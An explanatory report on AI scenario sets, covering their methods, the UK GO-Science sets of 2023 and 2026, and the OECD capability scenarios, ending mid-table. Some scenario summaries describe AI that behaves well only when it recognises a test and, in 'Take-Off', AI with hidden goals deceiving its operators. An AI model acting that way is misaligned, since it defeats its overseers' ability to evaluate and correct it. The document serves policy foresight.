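# Scenario sets for transformative AI: how they are built, tested in workshops and made precise enough to compare

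## What a scenario set is and what its builders must decide

A scenario set is a group of descriptions of possible futures, written together so that their differences show what is uncertain. Governments, international bodies and research groups have produced many such sets about artificial intelligence (AI) in recent years, because ministries, companies and armed forces have to plan while experts still disagree widely about where AI is heading.

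Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, compared the available estimates of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive for RAND, an American research organisation. (Language models drafted their text; the researchers directed, checked and revised it.) In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey from the year before. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Prediction markets and models based on computing power pointed to the 2030s, and some heads of leading AI companies expected AGI within the next one to four years.

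Wording explains part of the spread, since reframing a survey question can move the answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. But Sarma and colleagues also report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Debate does not reliably bring estimates together either. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI risk, cites a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction, argued for months about existential risk from AI without the two groups' estimates converging.

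Defence planners have long prepared for crises, such as one over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely they are. They pick cases that are plausible, serious and hard to prepare for, and Sarma and colleagues want AI planners to do the same.

### Scenario, scenario set, forecast

A scenario is a described possible future, or a path to one, which its author offers as plausible and not as a prediction. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, found that published definitions have much in common, although scholars of the subject often complain that nobody agrees on what the word means. They searched the literature since 1967 for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are", found 77 real definitions among 405 hits, and counted the words in them. The definitions largely agreed that a scenario concerns the future and forces outside the planner's control, is possible and plausible,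 takes the form of a story or description, and belongs to a set of meaningfully different alternatives. The last point had the least support, at about a fifth of the terms counted. The definitions also came mostly from one school of scenario planning, so some of the agreement may come from the sample.

A forecast is a statement of what its author expects to happen, usually with a date and often with a probability. For example, a forecaster might write, "There is a 25% chance that by the end of 2030 AI systems decide more than half of this country's tax cases without a human signature." A scenario writer might write, "It is 2030. AI systems decide most tax cases. The ministry made the change after years of staff shortages, and appeals have doubled." To make a set, the writer adds a second story where equally good systems exist but a court requires a human signature, and a third where the systems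 still make too many mistakes. The reader learns to watch the law, which is the only difference between the first two stories, and what the technology can do, which is the main difference between the last two.

Anyone can score the forecast at the end of 2030, although judging the forecaster takes many forecasts. The scenario can't be scored this way because its author never said it would happen, but a critic can still show that it contradicts itself, could not have come about, or was of no use to anyone.

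### Transformative AI

Many of these sets concern transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The comparison comes from a definition that Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed in 2016. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, prefer the term to its rivals but find it vague, since nobody has said what would count as "comparable". They use history to narrow it down. Nuclear weapons transformed war and diplomacy but little else. Electricity changed daily life nearly everywhere, yet on their reading it did not by itself alter the nature of civilisation as farming did. No motivated group could practically reverse any such change. An expert survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), instead defined transformative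 AI as AI that replaces humans in at least 50% of economically useful work. That is easier to check, but it leaves out any transformation that does not come about through its effect on jobs.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence describe what a system can do. Sarma and colleagues define AGI as systems able to perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Superintelligence surpasses even the most capable people in most or all domains. Transformative AI need be neither. Convergence Analysis gives two examples, a specialised system that makes energy abundant and an AI that a malicious person uses to design a lethal virus. Conversely, AGI might exist for years before firms and offices reorganise around it. The two survey medians above, for what machines can do and for the full automation of labour, are 69 years apart, which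 suggests that many researchers expect a long delay, although framing effects make the exact figure unreliable.

### From Kahn to the two-axis grid

Herman Kahn brought scenarios into planning at RAND in the 1950s. He wrote out different sequences of events that could lead to nuclear war with the Soviet Union, to persuade the US Air Force that many outcomes were possible and some were much better than others. The word "scenario" came from the theatre and the cinema; by one account, the humorist Leo Rosten suggested it after Hollywood had dropped it for "screenplay". Kahn later founded the Hudson Institute, whose *The Use of Scenarios* describes the purpose of scenarios as finding the branching points where a choice matters, and making up "artificial case histories" where real ones are scarce. It answers the complaint that scenarios are divorced from reality by saying that nobody yet knows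 the reality in question.

Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, took part in an exercise under Kahn in 1967 and then tried the method on the French energy market. He built four scenarios from two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and whether France would liberalise its oil rules or keep them. Wack writes in *Scenarios* (1985) that these helped little, because combining obvious uncertainties gave him obvious and conflicting strategies. He then looked for what was already settled. For example, if heavy rain falls on the upper Ganges, a flood will reach the cities downstream within days, and no one needs a scenario in which it doesn't. In oil, Wack's team noticed that no exporting country had both large reserves and the ability to spend the income from them, so none had a reason to pump as much as consumers wanted. The team's 1972 set therefore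 treated a supply disruption as the likely outcome. The team also included a family of scenarios without a disruption, one of which, the "three-miracles" scenario, was meant to show managers how much luck their existing plans required.

The disruption came in the autumn of 1973, but the scenarios had timed it for 1975. By Wack's own account, no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres had been acting on the warning. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on Shell's scenario archives, treats the success story as a myth that Wack and his disciple Peter Schwartz helped to spread. It argues that Shell also used scenarios to influence governments and the public, at a time when oil exporters and environmentalists were calling oil a limited resource. The most famous case for scenario planning therefore relies heavily on Wack's own testimony.

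Schwartz's 1991 book *The Art of the Long View* made one version of the method standard. A team chooses two critical uncertainties, factors that matter greatly to the outcome and whose course is unknown. The team draws each as an axis between two plausible extremes, then writes a story for each of the four corners of the resulting grid. For AI, the axes might be the speed of technical progress and the number of companies that control the best systems. Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007), in *The current state of scenario development*, counted more than two dozen ways to develop scenarios and regretted that most practitioners knew only this one. They credited the grid to Wack, although he had tried a grid of the same shape in France and found it inadequate.

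An older method, morphological analysis, can handle more than two uncertainties. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky described the morphological method in his *Halley lecture* (1948) as "an orderly way of looking at things". It lays out every possible solution to a problem before any is chosen, and Zwicky reported that it was used successfully on jet engines during the Second World War. To apply it to scenarios, builders list every combination of outcomes across several uncertainties and remove those whose outcomes could not occur together.

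### What two axes leave out

Suppose five uncertainties matter for AI: how fast it improves, who controls it, how reliably it follows instructions, how quickly employers adopt it, and whether states cooperate. If each can go one of two ways, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations. A grid with two of these uncertainties as axes has four cells, so each cell covers eight combinations, and the team must decide how to treat the other three uncertainties. It can hold them fixed in all four stories, but then readers will think these open questions are settled. It can also tie them to the axes, for instance by making fast progress always go with unreliable systems, but then the set includes a guess about how the two are related that no one has had to defend.

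The more serious loss is information about how uncertainties interact. Convergence Analysis builds a three-by-three grid from three dates for AGI (in about five years, in about twenty, or "business as usual") and three levels of difficulty in making AI safe. Which date is preferable depends on how hard safety is. Considering each axis alone, most people worried about AI would prefer twenty years to five, and easy safety to hard. But if safety is easy, the earlier date may be better because the benefits arrive sooner. A third factor could reverse the ranking of the cells in the same way, but a reader couldn't see that from a grid with only two axes.

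Each added axis multiplies the number of combinations. A study of EU competition law by Hua and Belfield used four factors with three values each and one with six, which gives 3⁴ × 6 = 486 combinations, and they ended up assessing most factors one at a time. Kilian and colleagues, with 14 factors, faced 15,116,544 combinations and used an expert survey and software to get down to four scenarios. Ritchey's *General Morphological Analysis* (2022) explains why the task is still feasible. Seven factors with six values each yield 279,936 combinations, but an analyst only has to judge which *pairs* of values can coexist. There are 21 pairs of factors, each with 36 pairs of values, so 756 judgements are enough. Striking out the impossible pairs typically removes 90% to 99% of the combinations. Even at 99%, some 2,800 would remain, and someone must still choose a handful. A morphological analyst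 makes that choice with the alternatives in view, whereas someone building a grid makes most of it at the start, by picking the axes.

### The choices every builder faces

Whatever the method, the people who build a set about AI have to answer the same questions.

- Does the set cover technical capability alone, or society too? "AI agents finish month-long software projects" is about capability; "and banks stop hiring junior programmers" is about society.
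- Which year? A set for 2030 can start from systems that companies are already building, while one for 2050 must allow for inventions nobody has made.
- One path or several? A builder can follow a single story month by month until AI does its own research, or sketch four different worlds of 2030.
- Must the scenarios exclude one another? "AI does most office work" and "one company owns the best systems" could both come true.
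- Must they cover every possibility? A set with AGI in five years and AGI in twenty has no place for AGI in eleven.
- Should each scenario carry a probability? "AI progress stalls before 2030: 15%."
- May a scenario assume new government action? In one story states license the training of large models; in another they keep the laws they have.

The year a scenario set runs to should follow from the decisions the set is meant to inform. Shell dropped its six-year horizon because oil projects took longer than that to plan and build, and asked its larger units to look fifteen years ahead. Convergence Analysis concentrates on the next ten years because society will have the least time to prepare if transformative AI arrives that soon.

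Builders must decide how many paths to describe. Kahn's scenarios were sequences of events, whereas Wack and his counterpart at General Electric, Ian Wilson, described end states and cared less about the steps. Writing a single detailed path forces an author to work out how one event leads to the next, but one path cannot show readers how differently things might go.

The probabilities of a set's scenarios add up to 100% only if exactly one scenario must come true, so a builder who wants to assign probabilities needs scenarios that are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. Adding detail lowers a scenario's probability. If a story has five steps and each has a 70% chance given the ones before, the whole story has a chance of 0.7⁵, or about 17%; with ten such steps, the chance falls below 3%. Detailed stories are therefore improbable, and scenarios with sizeable probabilities are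 broad classes such as "AGI before 2035".

Wack refused to use probabilities, and most of his successors agreed with him. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) summarises their objections. They argue that numbers suggest a precision nobody has and draw attention to the "most likely" story when an unlikely one may be more dangerous, and that teams that can agree on what is plausible rarely agree on how probable it is. They advise planners to treat all the scenarios as equally likely and prepare for each. Millett replies that people do not treat them equally, because executives drift towards the stories that suit their company's habits and hopes, and that having to state a probability brings the assumptions into the open. His evidence is his own experience of more than a hundred projects, mostly with software he helped to develop, so he is not a neutral source. Still,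 the advice to treat scenarios as equally likely has a weakness, because in a set of four that exclude one another and cover every possibility, it gives each a probability of 25% that nobody has argued for.

Builders must also decide how to treat government action. Most of the definitions that Spaniol and Rowland collected place a scenario's events largely outside the planner's control. A new AI law is such an event for a company, but it is a decision for the ministry that would draft it. If every scenario in the set already includes the law, the ministry cannot use the set to find out whether the law is needed. One solution is to write the scenarios under existing policy and then add the new measure to each in turn. Sarma and colleagues similarly ask forecasters to estimate how the course of AI would change under different policies, because an official cannot tell from a 20% chance of some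 event alone whether a given measure would make it less likely.

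## The UK Government Office for Science sets of 2023 and 2026

The British government has built two scenario sets on that plan. Both leave out future government measures so that officials can add one and see what it would change. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers and civil servants on scientific evidence, wrote the first set in 2023 for the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted that November. That set, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), is dated January 2024 but was not published until April 2025. The revised set, GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), followed in June 2026. Both describe the year 2030 and concentrate on frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date.

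### From 27 uncertainties to five stories

The 2023 team combined expert workshops with morphological analysis. It first identified 27 uncertainties through research and workshops, including whether developers can interpret what goes on inside a model and whether chip supply chains stay global. It then grouped these into five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns and can access it, how safe it is, how much people and businesses use it, and how far states cooperate.

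It then drew an axis for each and described what the two ends would look like in 2030. At the low end of capability, AI answers requests under human supervision and cannot improve itself. At the high end, an early form of AGI acts without human input and sets its own goals. Access ranges from a few large companies that control their models to a market full of start-ups and open-source developers. GO-Science calls it unrealistic to allow only two outcomes per axis, but needed to do so to keep the numbers manageable. This gave 32 combinations.

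To shorten the list, the team tested every outcome against every outcome on the other axes, which took 40 judgements (ten pairs of axes with four pairs of outcomes each). Thirteen combinations remained. Experts voted on these, which helped the team choose five that it considered diverse and interesting enough. Finally, the team wrote a story for each, put back the detail that the two-way choices had removed, and scored each story from 1 to 5 on every axis.

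### How 32 combinations become 13

If the low end of capability means that no AI system can finish an office project without human help, and the high end of use means that AI systems finish most office projects without human help, then a scenario cannot combine the two. Ruling out this pair removes 2³ = 8 combinations, because each of the other three of the five axes can still be at either end.

A second impossible pair also occurs in eight combinations, but some of those may already be gone. How many depends on which pair it is:

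- High use with unsafe systems, because firms won't hand work to systems they distrust. This pair shares "high use" with the first. Four combinations contain both pairs, so the two exclusions together remove 8 + 8 − 4 = 12.
- Open access with high cooperation, because states struggle to agree on rules for software that anyone can copy. This pair has no axis in common with the first. Two combinations contain both, and the total is 14.
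- High capability with open access, because only the richest firms can afford to build the best systems. No combination has both low and high capability, so nothing overlaps. The total is 16, half the list.

Four exclusions, applied in turn, can cut the list from 32 to 13. Excluding low capability with high use leaves 24, excluding high use with unsafe systems leaves 20, excluding unsafe systems with high cooperation leaves 16, and excluding high cooperation with open access leaves 13. These pairs are only an illustration, because GO-Science published the counts but not the pairs it excluded. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the step or contest a particular exclusion.

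That is a loss, because many exclusions are arguable. Unlike the two statements about office projects, high capability and open access do not logically contradict each other. The experts in the workshops thought that high capability fitted best with controlled access, since the strongest models would probably need computing power and data on a scale that favours big firms. But somebody might find a cheaper way to build such models.

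GO-Science kept that combination and used it in a scenario called *Unpredictable Advanced AI*, in which conflict disrupts the supply of chips and open-source developers turn to designs that need less computing power. In the late 2020s, they link several narrow systems, each good at only a small range of tasks, into powerful autonomous agents. If the team had ruled out the combinations that the experts doubted, it would have lost eight, including this one.

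### Who took part, and what they chose

GO-Science consulted over 70 experts from industry, universities and government for the scenarios and a companion paper on the risks of frontier AI. The experts included Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, Samuel Bowman of Anthropic and the philosopher Shannon Vallor. Twenty government bodies also contributed, from the Treasury to the Food Standards Agency. The office acknowledges that the experts developed and reviewed the set quickly to be in time for the summit, so it may have missed evidence or perspectives.

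The final five, in order of their capability scores, were these:

| 2023 scenario | Capability | Use | Access | Safety | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

In *AI Disrupts the Workforce*, reliable narrow systems owned by big companies take over jobs in accounting, freight and other sectors, and the public turns against them. *AI "Wild West"* has many moderately capable systems, some from authoritarian states, and a wave of fraud and identity theft. In *Advanced AI on a Knife Edge*, a company launches what it calls an AGI. The system passes every agreed check, but the evaluators cannot tell whether it behaves well only because it recognises a test. Some of the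 experts thought this scenario implausible by 2030, while others thought it plausible enough to plan for. In *AI Disappoints*, systems stay inaccurate and investors move on to fusion and quantum computing.

The experts thought low capability fitted best with open access and less safe systems, but *AI Disappoints*, a low-capability scenario, scores 1 on access and 4 on safety. The method allows this because the consistency check removes only combinations that cannot happen, and voters may then prefer an unusual one. The story does not fully match its access score, though, because it describes open-source developers catching up with the big laboratories, while a score of 1 means those laboratories are firmly in control.

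Choosing scenarios by vote can produce a set with little variety, because people who vote for one scenario at a time may pick five that resemble each other. None of the chosen scenarios scores above 3 on cooperation, so an official could not use the set to test how a policy would fare if states worked closely together. GO-Science does not report the tally or list the eight rejected scenarios, so it is hard to know how much the voters decided and how much the team did. Cross-impact balance analysis, which scores how strongly each outcome favours or hinders the others, would at least have given the voters a ranking to work from.

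### Thirty-two members of the public

GO-Science and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, also hired the research company Thinks to find out what people outside the field thought of the scenarios. Thinks recruited 32 people from three places, with a mix of backgrounds and opinions about AI, and each attended two workshops. At the first, held in person, they discussed how much safety, capability, use and "constraints" mattered. They then worked through summaries of the five scenarios, identified opportunities and risks, considered how plausible each scenario was, and discussed the four factors again. At the second, held online, they reviewed the researchers' analysis of the first workshop, ranked the main risks and opportunities, and said who should deal with them.

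Participants put safety first and would accept less capable AI to get it. They thought government and regulators were responsible for making sure AI was used safely and for protecting jobs. They saw mass job losses as inevitable, and some felt that *Unpredictable Advanced AI* was already starting to happen. Their favourite scenario was *AI Disappoints*, which one participant liked because "society is still here, and jobs are still here". They disagreed about whether it was realistic. Some remembered earlier technologies that had failed to deliver, while others expected society to keep pushing for the next breakthrough.

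GO-Science had deliberately left largely favourable futures out of the set, so participants were choosing among five troubled worlds, and they chose the least eventful one. The facilitators told them about the omission and reminded them of it throughout. The office concedes that the design probably made risks easier to name than opportunities, but adds that participants had voiced more worry than excitement before they saw any scenario. The organisers also replaced the access uncertainty with "constraints", a broader heading that included laws and regulation, so the support for constraints is hard to map back onto the five axes. The exercise shows which concerns people raise and why, but not how common those concerns are in the country. The office describes it as smaller and faster than it should have been.

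### How the first set had aged by 2026

By June 2026 AI had already passed the low end of the 2023 capability axis, even though that end was meant to be a plausible extreme for 2030. Systems there still answered requests under human supervision, whereas GO-Science wrote in 2026 that AI systems operated with high autonomy and surpassed experts in certain fields. The top of the range also moved. In 2023 the office listed an AI that improves itself until it exceeds all humans at every task as a "wildcard", possible by 2030 but not likely. In 2026 something close to it became one of the five scenarios.

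Each 2023 story also named turning points for 2025, which readers can now check. In *AI Disappoints*, investors suddenly pulled out that year, causing a brief financial crisis. External funding for AI companies instead rose by more than 200% in 2025, according to GO-Science's later figures. In *AI "Wild West"*, AI products from authoritarian states won customers abroad with low prices, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system trained for a fraction of what Western competitors spent. A single match is weak evidence for the rest of a story, but a missed turning point means that AI can now reach that future only by a different route from the one described.

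### What the 2026 revision changed

For the revision, GO-Science worked with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The team rewrote the evidence and all the stories but kept the framework. It renamed the level of use "adoption" and, on the advice of peer reviewers, separated labour displacement from it, because how widely firms use AI and how this affects jobs are separate questions. For example, a bank might give every analyst an AI assistant and dismiss nobody. The team moved constraints such as computing power and data from the access uncertainty to capability, and renamed safety "security".

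Six axes with two outcomes each would give 64 combinations. GO-Science reports no second round of elimination or voting, so the 2026 scenarios are based on those selected in 2023 and the team's own judgement.

Both sets score scenarios from 1 to 5, but the 2026 edition explains more carefully what the ends mean. A 1 is the lowest plausible outcome for 2030 and a 5 is the highest, measured from 2026. A capability score of 1 therefore still means AI well beyond that of 2026, and a security score of 5 still allows some malicious use. Global Government Forum's news report *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) wrongly describes the axes as running from the least to the most unpredictable outcome, when both ends are equally uncertain in advance. The office describes only the two ends in words, so telling a 3 from a 4 is a matter of judgement.

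On capability the new set recognises three trajectories, and an annex sets them out side by side so that departments can use them alone.

- Progress slows. AI writes nearly all code and matches a competent human assistant at well-scoped tasks, those whose goal, limits and test of success are stated before work starts. People remain better at open-ended work such as negotiation and strategy.
- Progress continues. AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and can finish projects that would take an experienced worker a month or longer.
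- Progress takes off. AI does its own research and development, improves rapidly as a result, and outperforms experts at virtually every cognitive task.

GO-Science drew on measurements of task length, the time a human expert needs for work that AI can complete, for these trajectories, but it warns that the trajectories are not extrapolated from any one benchmark.

| 2026 scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
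|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In *Slow Burn*, a market correction in 2028 reduces investment, and firms adopt AI about as gradually as they adopted electricity. In *Open Frontier*, AI has the same capability, but open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, nearly catch up with the best proprietary ones. AI becomes cheap, many countries gain from it, and attackers generally stay ahead of defenders.

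*Augmented Growth* and *Transformation Economy* also share a capability level. In the first, people stay involved in most tasks, firms use AI to produce more instead of cutting staff, and unemployment stays stable. In the second, two American companies dominate the market and most firms automate jobs that people can do remotely. Only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, and the fall in their spending cancels almost all the growth expected from advanced AI.

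*Take-Off* is the most dangerous of the five scenarios. The United States and China race each other. The leading AI acquired hidden goals during training, and it deceives its operators while running critical systems.

Pairing scenarios at the same capability level is an improvement on the 2023 set. Readers who disagree about how fast AI will advance can still compare *Augmented Growth* with *Transformation Economy* and see that equally capable systems may lead to a boom or to mass unemployment. But the comparison can't show which factor makes the difference, because all five other scores change at once. *Take-Off* has no partner, so no scenario shows what very rapid progress would mean with secure systems or cooperating states.

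Another annex matches each scenario to its closest predecessor and gives reasons for the main changes. The workforce scenario's adoption score rose from 3 to 5, because AI cannot displace workers on a large scale unless many firms adopt it. The team lowered the capability score from 3 in *AI "Wild West"* to 1 in *Open Frontier* to represent a slowdown. *Slow Burn* replaced *AI Disappoints* because the office no longer thought AI was likely to disappoint conclusively. The team also added a wholly new scenario, *Augmented Growth*, to balance risks with opportunities.

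In the biggest change, the team merged *Unpredictable Advanced AI* into *Advanced AI on a Knife Edge*, judging that the two overlapped, and called the result *Take-Off*. The two had scored far apart on access, safety and use in 2023, but that had not been enough to make them different stories. The safety score fell from 4 to 1, which is a much better fit for a system that nobody can properly evaluate. One 2023 scenario combined top capability with open access, the disputable pair discussed above, but after the merger none does. A department that wants to prepare for very powerful models that anyone can download therefore has to work from *Open Frontier*, the scenario with the lowest capability.

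The annex lists *Slow Burn* with a score of 2 on access, but the scenario itself has a 3. The annex also gives no reason why the workforce scenario's capability score fell from 4 to 3. These slips matter little to someone reading the stories, but anyone using the scores as data should check them first.

GO-Science stress-tested the drafts by having others challenge their assumptions in expert workshops and peer review. Thirteen government bodies contributed to the workshops, and the office names sixteen outside experts who reviewed the work or gave advice, including the economists Diane Coyle and Anton Korinek. The reorganised uncertainties show that reviewers had some influence. The office does not otherwise record which objections they raised or which objections changed a story, so it is hard to assess the claim that the scenarios passed a test.

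### Policy, overlap and likelihood

GO-Science acknowledged in 2023 that leaving UK policy out of its scenarios was unrealistic, because nobody could plausibly imagine the government doing nothing until 2030. Most of the experts thought that good outcomes would require government action, so leaving it out of that first set also excluded good outcomes.

The rule is harder to keep in a favourable scenario such as *Augmented Growth*. There, the EU and the Five Eyes countries have agreed on safety standards for the most capable systems. The UK belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance, so it has presumably signed up. AI has also transformed public services, which could hardly happen without government decisions. An official cannot use this scenario to judge whether joining such a standard is worthwhile, because the UK has already joined. The other four scenarios are better suited to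 that question.

The finished scenarios can also overlap, although the original 32 combinations exclude one another, since capability cannot be at the low and the high end at once. GO-Science expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios or to pass from one into another. *Transformation Economy*, for instance, could turn into something like *Take-Off* after 2030 if AI research became fully automatic. This is realistic, but it makes the set harder to use as an early warning. The office asks departments how they would know which future they were moving towards. They could not tell from AI writing nearly all code, because it does so in every scenario. The share of displaced workers who find new jobs and the number of companies competing at the frontier would be better signs.

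GO-Science puts likelihoods outside the scope of its report because, it reasons, more data or calculation cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. Yet its findings include some judgements of likelihood. One key finding is that a few companies will probably continue to dominate frontier AI, or dominate it even more. If so, *Open Frontier*, where many companies and countries compete, must be less likely than a reader would guess from seeing it as one of five equal options. Other findings rest on what happens in "most futures". But the team selected its five scenarios for variety rather than as a sample of possible futures, so the fact that adoption is rapid in most of them reflects how the team wrote them.

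The office also acknowledges assuming that more capable AI generally leads to more adoption. It warns that law, culture, cost or restricted access could limit the adoption of even very good systems, and that fewer people might then lose their jobs. The assumption shaped the 2026 set, in which every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more scores 4 or 5 for adoption. Three of the 2023 scenarios did not fit this pattern. The revision raised adoption in the workforce scenario, lowered capability in the successor to *AI "Wild West"*, and merged the clearest exception, *Unpredictable Advanced AI* (5 for capability, 2 for use), into *Take-Off*. The 2026 set therefore has no scenario in which AI is powerful but most organisations fail to use it. This is a serious omission, because a government that hopes to raise productivity would want to plan for that future. Scoring displacement separately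 from adoption did help, because *Augmented Growth* and *Take-Off* have the same adoption score but displacement scores of 2 and 5.

### What departments do with the scenarios

To stress-test a policy, officials ask of each scenario what would make the policy easier or harder to deliver, whether people in 2030 would call it a success, who would gain and who would lose, and what the department should start, stop or change now. For example, few people would need a grant that retrains office workers in *Slow Burn*. In *Augmented Growth*, the grant could pay for courses in supervising AI, because many of the new jobs involve that work. In *Transformation Economy*, the new jobs call for manual skill or personal contact, and those courses would not prepare people for them. A grant that lets applicants choose their field would work better across the three scenarios.

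The office also recommends working backwards from a preferred future to the steps that would lead there, and testing plans against sudden shocks such as a safety check that turns out not to work.

GO-Science says that departments across government have used the 2023 scenarios and regularly ask for them, but the only case it describes in detail uses the new set. The Department of Health and Social Care assumed that AI would be highly capable, reasoning that the question for the health service was how to deploy advanced AI and benefit from it. It therefore kept only *Augmented Growth*, *Transformation Economy* and *Take-Off*, and extended each beyond its original span to put the system under more strain. Staff compared the three scenarios' effects on the health system, social care, patients, the workforce and equity. They then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others about whether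 the scenarios were credible and what was missing, coded the anonymised transcripts by theme, and revised the scenarios in response.

The department turned a general set into one for its own field, as GO-Science had hoped. It also dropped both scenarios in which progress slows. A health service that counts on AI to relieve staff shortages would learn most from those two, because in them the relief might not come. The account ends with the refined scenarios and includes no plan or budget that the department changed because of them.

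## How the OECD's expert group narrowed and defined its capability scenarios

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that compares and advises on policy, began with scenarios for 2030 that vary only what the best AI systems can do, whereas the British sets vary five or six factors at once. The OECD left jobs, ownership and diplomacy for later work.

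The choice came from the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures, which had grown to more than 65 members by mid-2024. Its co-chairs are Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Francesca Rossi of IBM, and Michael Schönstein of the German Federal Chancellery. The group meets under the Chatham House Rule, so the published summaries seldom show who made which argument.

### Choosing the subject

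At their fifth meeting, in June 2024, the members disagreed about how much attention AGI deserved (OECD, 2024). Several wanted a separate stream of work on it and asked what governments should do if it arrived by 2027. Others thought people already talked about it too much. One member argued that narrow but increasingly capable systems could pose great challenges without ever reaching AGI, and that big technology companies often drive the AGI debate to raise money.

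Another member suggested writing about "mediocre futures", in which a few capabilities advance dramatically and everything else stays the same. For instance, language models might become far more capable but still state falsehoods as fact. With so few changes, a reader could trace the effects of each one and see which policy it calls for.

That November the group agreed that scenarios were its strength and planned two kinds. The first would define possible future capabilities and gather the evidence for each. The second would build on the first and explore effects on particular fields, such as health care, education or energy. According to the OECD (2024) summary of this sixth meeting, one expert insisted on understanding the technology first, arguing that nobody could predict its effects otherwise. Others asked for scenarios about social change and about developing countries.

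### The draft of March 2025

Schönstein presented a draft of the capability scenarios at the seventh meeting, which the OECD (2025) also summarised. The draft had four levels for 2035: a plateau, an incremental advance, a substantial advance and a transformative advance. It described each level on three dimensions: how well AI performs particular tasks, how wide a range of tasks it can handle, and whether it keeps learning after its release ("continual learning"). The scenarios were to be mutually exclusive. The group would collect evidence for and against each, then assess its relative likelihood and policy implications.

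Participants liked the approach and agreed that the four levels covered the plausible range, but they found a good deal wrong with the draft.

Several experts objected to using a single line of rising capability, because systems at the same level could combine different abilities, and their effects would depend on the combination. One system might write software for days but be useless in a conversation among five people, while another had the opposite strengths. One expert wondered whether robotics belonged under task performance, and another wanted to include speed.

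Experts also objected that the scenarios left out social and political factors, such as who controls the leading models, how widely people use them and how states govern them. Some said it would be hard to draw any conclusions for policy without these factors.

There was no clear line between an incremental advance and a substantial one. AI that could finish two-week projects in 2035, for example, might have counted as either. This was a serious fault because the scenarios were supposed to be mutually exclusive, and without a clear line the same future could fit two of them.

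Some participants thought continual learning was the wrong thing to measure. A law firm that receives a new AI model every month, trained on the latest judgments, gains much of what it would gain from a model that learned from each case. These participants proposed agency, autonomy or long-term planning as the third dimension instead.

Several experts thought the target year was too late because AI might advance extremely fast and policymakers needed to know about 2030. Participants agreed that it would help to consider several dates, such as 2027, 2030 and 2035.

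The experts expected a plateau in AI capabilities to coincide with a collapse in investment. They also pointed out that existing capabilities would continue to spread through the economy after the technology stopped improving.

### Breadth against comparability

Some experts resisted the demand for social factors because they wanted to restrict the variables. They argued that AI scenarios must have limits to be rigorous and comparable.

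The advocates of breadth had a point, because an AI that does a month of accounting work calls for one policy if two companies sell it at a high price and another if anyone can download it. But so did the other side, because the advocates of breadth named at least six further factors: value alignment (whether AI pursues what people want from it), reliability, agency, concentration of control, adoption and governance. Even with only two values each, these would turn four capability levels into 4 × 2⁶ = 256 combinations. A team that picked a handful would have the same problem as the British, with several things changing at once.

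Under the proposed compromise, the group would first write scenarios only about the technical capabilities of frontier systems, leaving out how widely people deploy them and who has access. Later work would add the social setting. Experts thought frontier capabilities might be easier to predict than deployment and social effects, which bring their own uncertainties.

This was a sensible order, but the published set left out more than the settlement required. Value alignment is a property of the systems, not of their deployment, yet none of the four scenarios specifies whether AI pursues the goals its operators intended. Reliability rises with capability, and there is no variant in which the powerful systems of the upper two scenarios persistently make up facts, although that was the original example of a "mediocre future".

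Russell ended the discussion by announcing a survey of the participants to shape further workshops. In January 2026 this seventh meeting was still the last on the OECD's list of the group's meeting summaries, so outsiders have to infer what happened next from the finished paper.

### From draft to published set

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) is a working paper published in February 2026 and does not represent the OECD's official views. It draws on published research, interviews, foresight methods and trend extrapolation, using information available up to October 2025.

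| | Draft, March 2025 | Paper, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Plateau; incremental, substantial and transformative advance | Progress Stalls, Slows, Continues, Accelerates |
| Described by | Task performance, range of tasks, continual learning | Nine abilities, from language to robotics |
| Year | 2035 | 2030 |
| Coverage | Mutually exclusive scenarios | Broad classes that leave some plausible paths out |
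| Likelihood | To be assessed | No probabilities |
| Variants | None | Eight |

The new scenario names describe the pace of AI progress instead of its size, so the team could set the boundaries between scenarios by comparison with progress from 2020 to 2025. In *Progress Continues*, advances from 2025 to 2030 are as remarkable as those of the previous five years. They are less remarkable in *Progress Slows* and more remarkable in *Progress Accelerates*. Because people can disagree about how remarkable an advance is, the team also gave each scenario indicator scores and task lengths.

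| Scenario | The best AI systems in 2030 | What people still contribute | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
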